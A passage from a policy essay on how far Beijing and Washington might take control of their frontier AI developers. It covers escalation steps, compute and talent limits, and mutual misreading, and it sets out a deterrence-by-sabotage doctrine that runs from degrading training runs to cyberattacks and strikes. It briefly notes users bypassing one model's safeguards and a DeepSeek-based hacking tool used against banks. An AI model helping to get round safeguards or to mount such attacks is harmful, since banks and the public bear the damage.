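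The Ant and Manus cases are only limited evidence of how quickly Beijing can act. Regulators stopped Ant's share listing within weeks of Jack Ma's speech, but more than two years passed before Ma gave up control of the company. The planning agency ordered Meta to undo the Manus purchase about four months after the companies agreed to it. In both cases officials blocked or reversed a deal, which doesn't show how quickly they could take over a research programme and keep it working.

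Washington can also forbid things quickly, as when it acted against Fable three days after the launch. The assumed gap between 3 and 12 months therefore concerns the time needed to establish lasting command, which American companies can contest in court. A war or a major cyberattack could greatly reduce the American figure.

### What would make Beijing take command?

The Cairo Review essay describes five conditions under which Chinese leaders might go beyond steering. The table compares these conditions with the situation in December 2026.

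| Possible trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One developer becomes indispensable and resists official guidance | None known, and with at least ten developers each is easier to replace |
| A model causes a serious safety or political incident | None known in China on that scale |
| A crisis over Taiwan, a military clash or sanctions threatens the country or its access to compute | American chip controls are tight, but the two governments have a trade truce |
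| American developers pass a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies with other priorities | Partly met, given Mythos and the faster progress at Anthropic |
| Companies' use of foreign data centres or capital puts compute beyond Beijing's control | More than a third of China's compute is abroad, but officials wanted companies to keep most of their new H200 chips outside the mainland |

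The essayist suggests that American progress may be the most important of these. It is also the one Beijing can do least about. If Chinese leaders learned that an American company had automated most of its research, they might decide that companies competing for customers could not be trusted to catch up, even if no Chinese company had misbehaved.

An incident could come with less warning. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A similar attack on Chinese banks would give officials a strong reason to restrict open releases, even if DeepSeek had followed every rule.

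Beijing would probably not begin by seizing a company. The essayist lists several milder measures without ranking them, but those that need the least new machinery would probably come first:

1. **Tighter licensing.** Officials could extend the approval system to models that companies use only internally, and stop granting automatic licences for open releases.
2. **Guaranteed access.** They could require accounts on unreleased models and place more Party or government staff inside the companies.
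3. **Control of compute.** They could decide which developer receives the chips waiting in Hong Kong, then assign state-owned data centres to chosen projects.
4. **Joint projects.** They could make developers work with state enterprises or national laboratories.
5. **Direct instructions.** They could tell a developer what to train, by when and for whom.
6. **Formal nationalization.** They could take ownership if a company was both essential and unmanageable.

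At around the third and fourth steps, the state would move from vetoing companies' plans to directing their work. A company that must show officials its next model can still choose the model's purpose, but it has much less choice once officials assign its chips and researchers to a project. Publicly known Chinese policy includes parts of the first and third steps, through the export licences and the rationing of H200 chips.

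### Authority without attention, chips or talent

Complete authority over AI developers helps a state only once its leaders decide to use it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines than in AGI. Matthew Johnson disagrees in the Jamestown Foundation article, pointing to official milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But the chips left in Hong Kong suggest that China's leaders don't expect a decisive takeoff soon. They could therefore start using their authority too late, even if they then act very quickly.

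State control also cannot give China chips it does not have. Most AI models are trained on processors called GPUs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. A Chinese project that used every cluster in the country would therefore have a fifth of America's total computing power. An American company with more than a fifth of that total could match the Chinese project without help from Washington.

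China is in a better position on talent. The Council on Foreign Relations says it trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented ones. Travel limits can keep researchers in the country but may deter those abroad from returning.

Heavy control could also slow the researchers who stay. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, these promises suggest Beijing knows that frontier AI depends on more than orders. Companies also learn from foreign developers who use their open models, and a secret state project would lose much of that knowledge.

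The square rule in Cotra's example can be applied in reverse to compare these costs with the benefits. If labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. A takeover that doubled a developer's compute but halved its research labour would leave the rate unchanged, because 2 × 0.5 is 1. If compute doubled and the developer lost only a quarter of its labour, discoveries would come about 22% faster. Labour here means useful work, so if a researcher stays but spends half the week reporting to officials, the developer loses half of that researcher's labour.

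State command could therefore help China if Beijing pooled several companies' chips and kept their best people motivated. It has a better chance of doing this for a few months than for several years. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that Party rule can mobilise enormous resources and produce isolated successes like DeepSeek, which it compares to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. Lasting growth, on this view, also needs secure property rights, enforceable contracts and strong demand. A 36-month takeoff would give America the most time to catch up. Excessive state control would also harm China most in a takeoff of that length, because it would have time to drive out founders and discourage new ones.

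### What Americans conclude from Chinese control

The House chairmen's report of 20 November 2026 is the clearest recent example of American politicians acting on a belief that the Chinese state controls the country's AI developers. The inquiry began in April, when the chairmen criticised Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

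The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

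The report supports the claim that developers answer to Beijing partly by listing state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, all of which it says help the companies sell at a loss. The funding is real, but it mostly serves as an incentive and has given the state little voting power in the companies. The report's foreword also leaves out how often the companies and the state want different things, as they did over imports of H200 chips.

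Some of the chairmen's worries do not depend on who controls the companies. They write that in September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US standards institute NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Criminals can misuse such a model whether or not the Chinese state controls Zhipu.

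The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Yet by their own dates, Zhipu reached this level about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is close to the usual lag. The more worrying change is how much a model from six months ago can do. Zhipu's release also suggests that Beijing didn't recognise the danger, didn't mind it or wasn't ready to stop it, and none of these fits a state fully in charge of its developers.

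The report's 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight initiative, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and making a product's AI components traceable, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

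These measures would restrict Chinese products and help American competitors, but they would not put the US government in charge of OpenAI or Google. The strongest American interventions of 2026 had other immediate causes, namely the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic and the discovery that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. So far, belief in Chinese state control has pushed Washington more towards trade barriers than towards controlling American developers.

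That could change. The Cairo Review's essayist names four things that might push Washington further:

- a model that passes a widely recognised danger threshold
- a leap in ability that regulators learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that Beijing had combined frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

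Only the last of these is about China. An unreleased American model that officials discovered late could lead to a takeover even if China had done nothing.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have promoted the idea of an AI race. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Companies have their own reasons to spread this message, since they can use it to ask for government contracts, cheap electricity or lighter regulation. But officials who believe it may also conclude that companies should not be left in charge of AI.

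Accusations of theft make the Chinese state's role look even larger. In testimony to the House Select Committee, Yusuf Mahmood described Chinese companies' successes as part of an illicit, state-backed campaign to extract American technology. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, better security at American companies would slow them more than an American national project would, and spies could target that project too.

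Hendrycks and colleagues, including Wang, describe practical problems with a US national project. It would probably use the Defense Production Act to direct chips to a remote site staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The site would be visible by satellite and vulnerable to attack. They expect China to try to stop such a project rather than wait to see who won.

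### How precautions look like mobilisation

Each government can take a step for safety or self-defence that looks to the other like preparation for a national project. Suppose the US government asks developers to let the National Security Agency test new models before release. American officials may want to find dangerous hacking abilities before criminals do. Chinese officials will notice that the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and that it would see the models weeks before anyone could defend against them.

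Beijing might respond by limiting researchers' travel and keeping its most capable models at home. It could sincerely be trying to prevent theft and misuse, but Americans would see a state locking up strategic assets. They might tighten chip controls further, which would give Beijing more reason to pool the chips it had. After a few rounds, both governments could have much more control over their developers than either had planned.

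According to a Cairo Review essay, this kind of misreading has already begun. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. A former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and American executives' comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons strengthen that impression. American analysts, in turn, often treat Chinese steering as effectively nationalization.

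State shareholdings are also easy to misread. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, observed in June that both governments were considering stakes in leading developers, which made their strategies look more alike than they were. A headline about a state fund investing in DeepSeek would suggest state control to an American reader, though Liang kept nearly all the votes. Readers in Beijing would get the same impression from a headline about the US government owning part of OpenAI, even if the shares carried no votes.

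Misreading is only part of the problem, because many of these measures have both defensive and offensive uses. Early access to a model helps the NSA protect American hospitals and also helps it attack Chinese networks. Better explanations would not remove the offensive use. They could help more with measures that have little military value, such as incident reports, or with plans that one side has exaggerated.

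The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has held back an international framework for safe AI. A separate essay on nationalization calls for narrow talks about dangerous capabilities, notice before risky releases, the security of model parameters and communication in a crisis. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body like the nuclear inspectorate, possibly including China. Sharing a defensive version of Mythos with China would be much harder politically, because American officials would fear giving away hacking tools.

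### Deterrence by sabotage

The fourth premise is that if China mobilises, America will have to as well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another response, stopping the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect sabotage by its rivals.

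They argue that a rival's project threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails. A rival that builds and controls superintelligence can dictate terms to everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may endanger all countries. Other states would therefore prefer to disable the project early.

States would begin by spying on a developer's staff and offices, then secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often. They could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is much easier than defence, because burying a large data centre would add years and enormous cost without keeping out hackers or disloyal staff.

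If they are right, a quick takeover by Beijing could make China's developers a more attractive target without giving the country a lasting lead. The same would be true of an American national project. Both governments would then have a reason to keep their developers visibly commercial and to avoid concentrating them at one secret site.

Deterrence needs clearer signals than AI now provides. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but METR needed weeks of privileged access to estimate how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and it remained very uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about *recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They write that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic hasn't reached recursion, but a foreign government couldn't easily tell when it had.

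Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that look like ordinary faults, because they cause less diplomatic damage. But a developer will not be deterred if it blames a sabotaged training run on bad luck, and it may blame a foreign government for a real fault. Their proposals for clear escalation ladders, inspections and data centres far from cities would reduce these dangers, but need the two governments to cooperate.

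Exaggerating Chinese state control would make the standoff more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers. An American official who believed every Chinese developer answered to Beijing would struggle to make that distinction, and might see Alibaba's commercial cloud as part of a national project. Some of the relevant chips are in Malaysia, so an attack on them would also involve a third country.

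Chinese sabotage could even help the US government take control of the country's AI developers. In the hypothetical six-month takeoff, the US government needed 12 months to do this and ran out of time. If China delayed the leading American project by more than six months, the US government would have enough time and could use the attack to justify the takeover.
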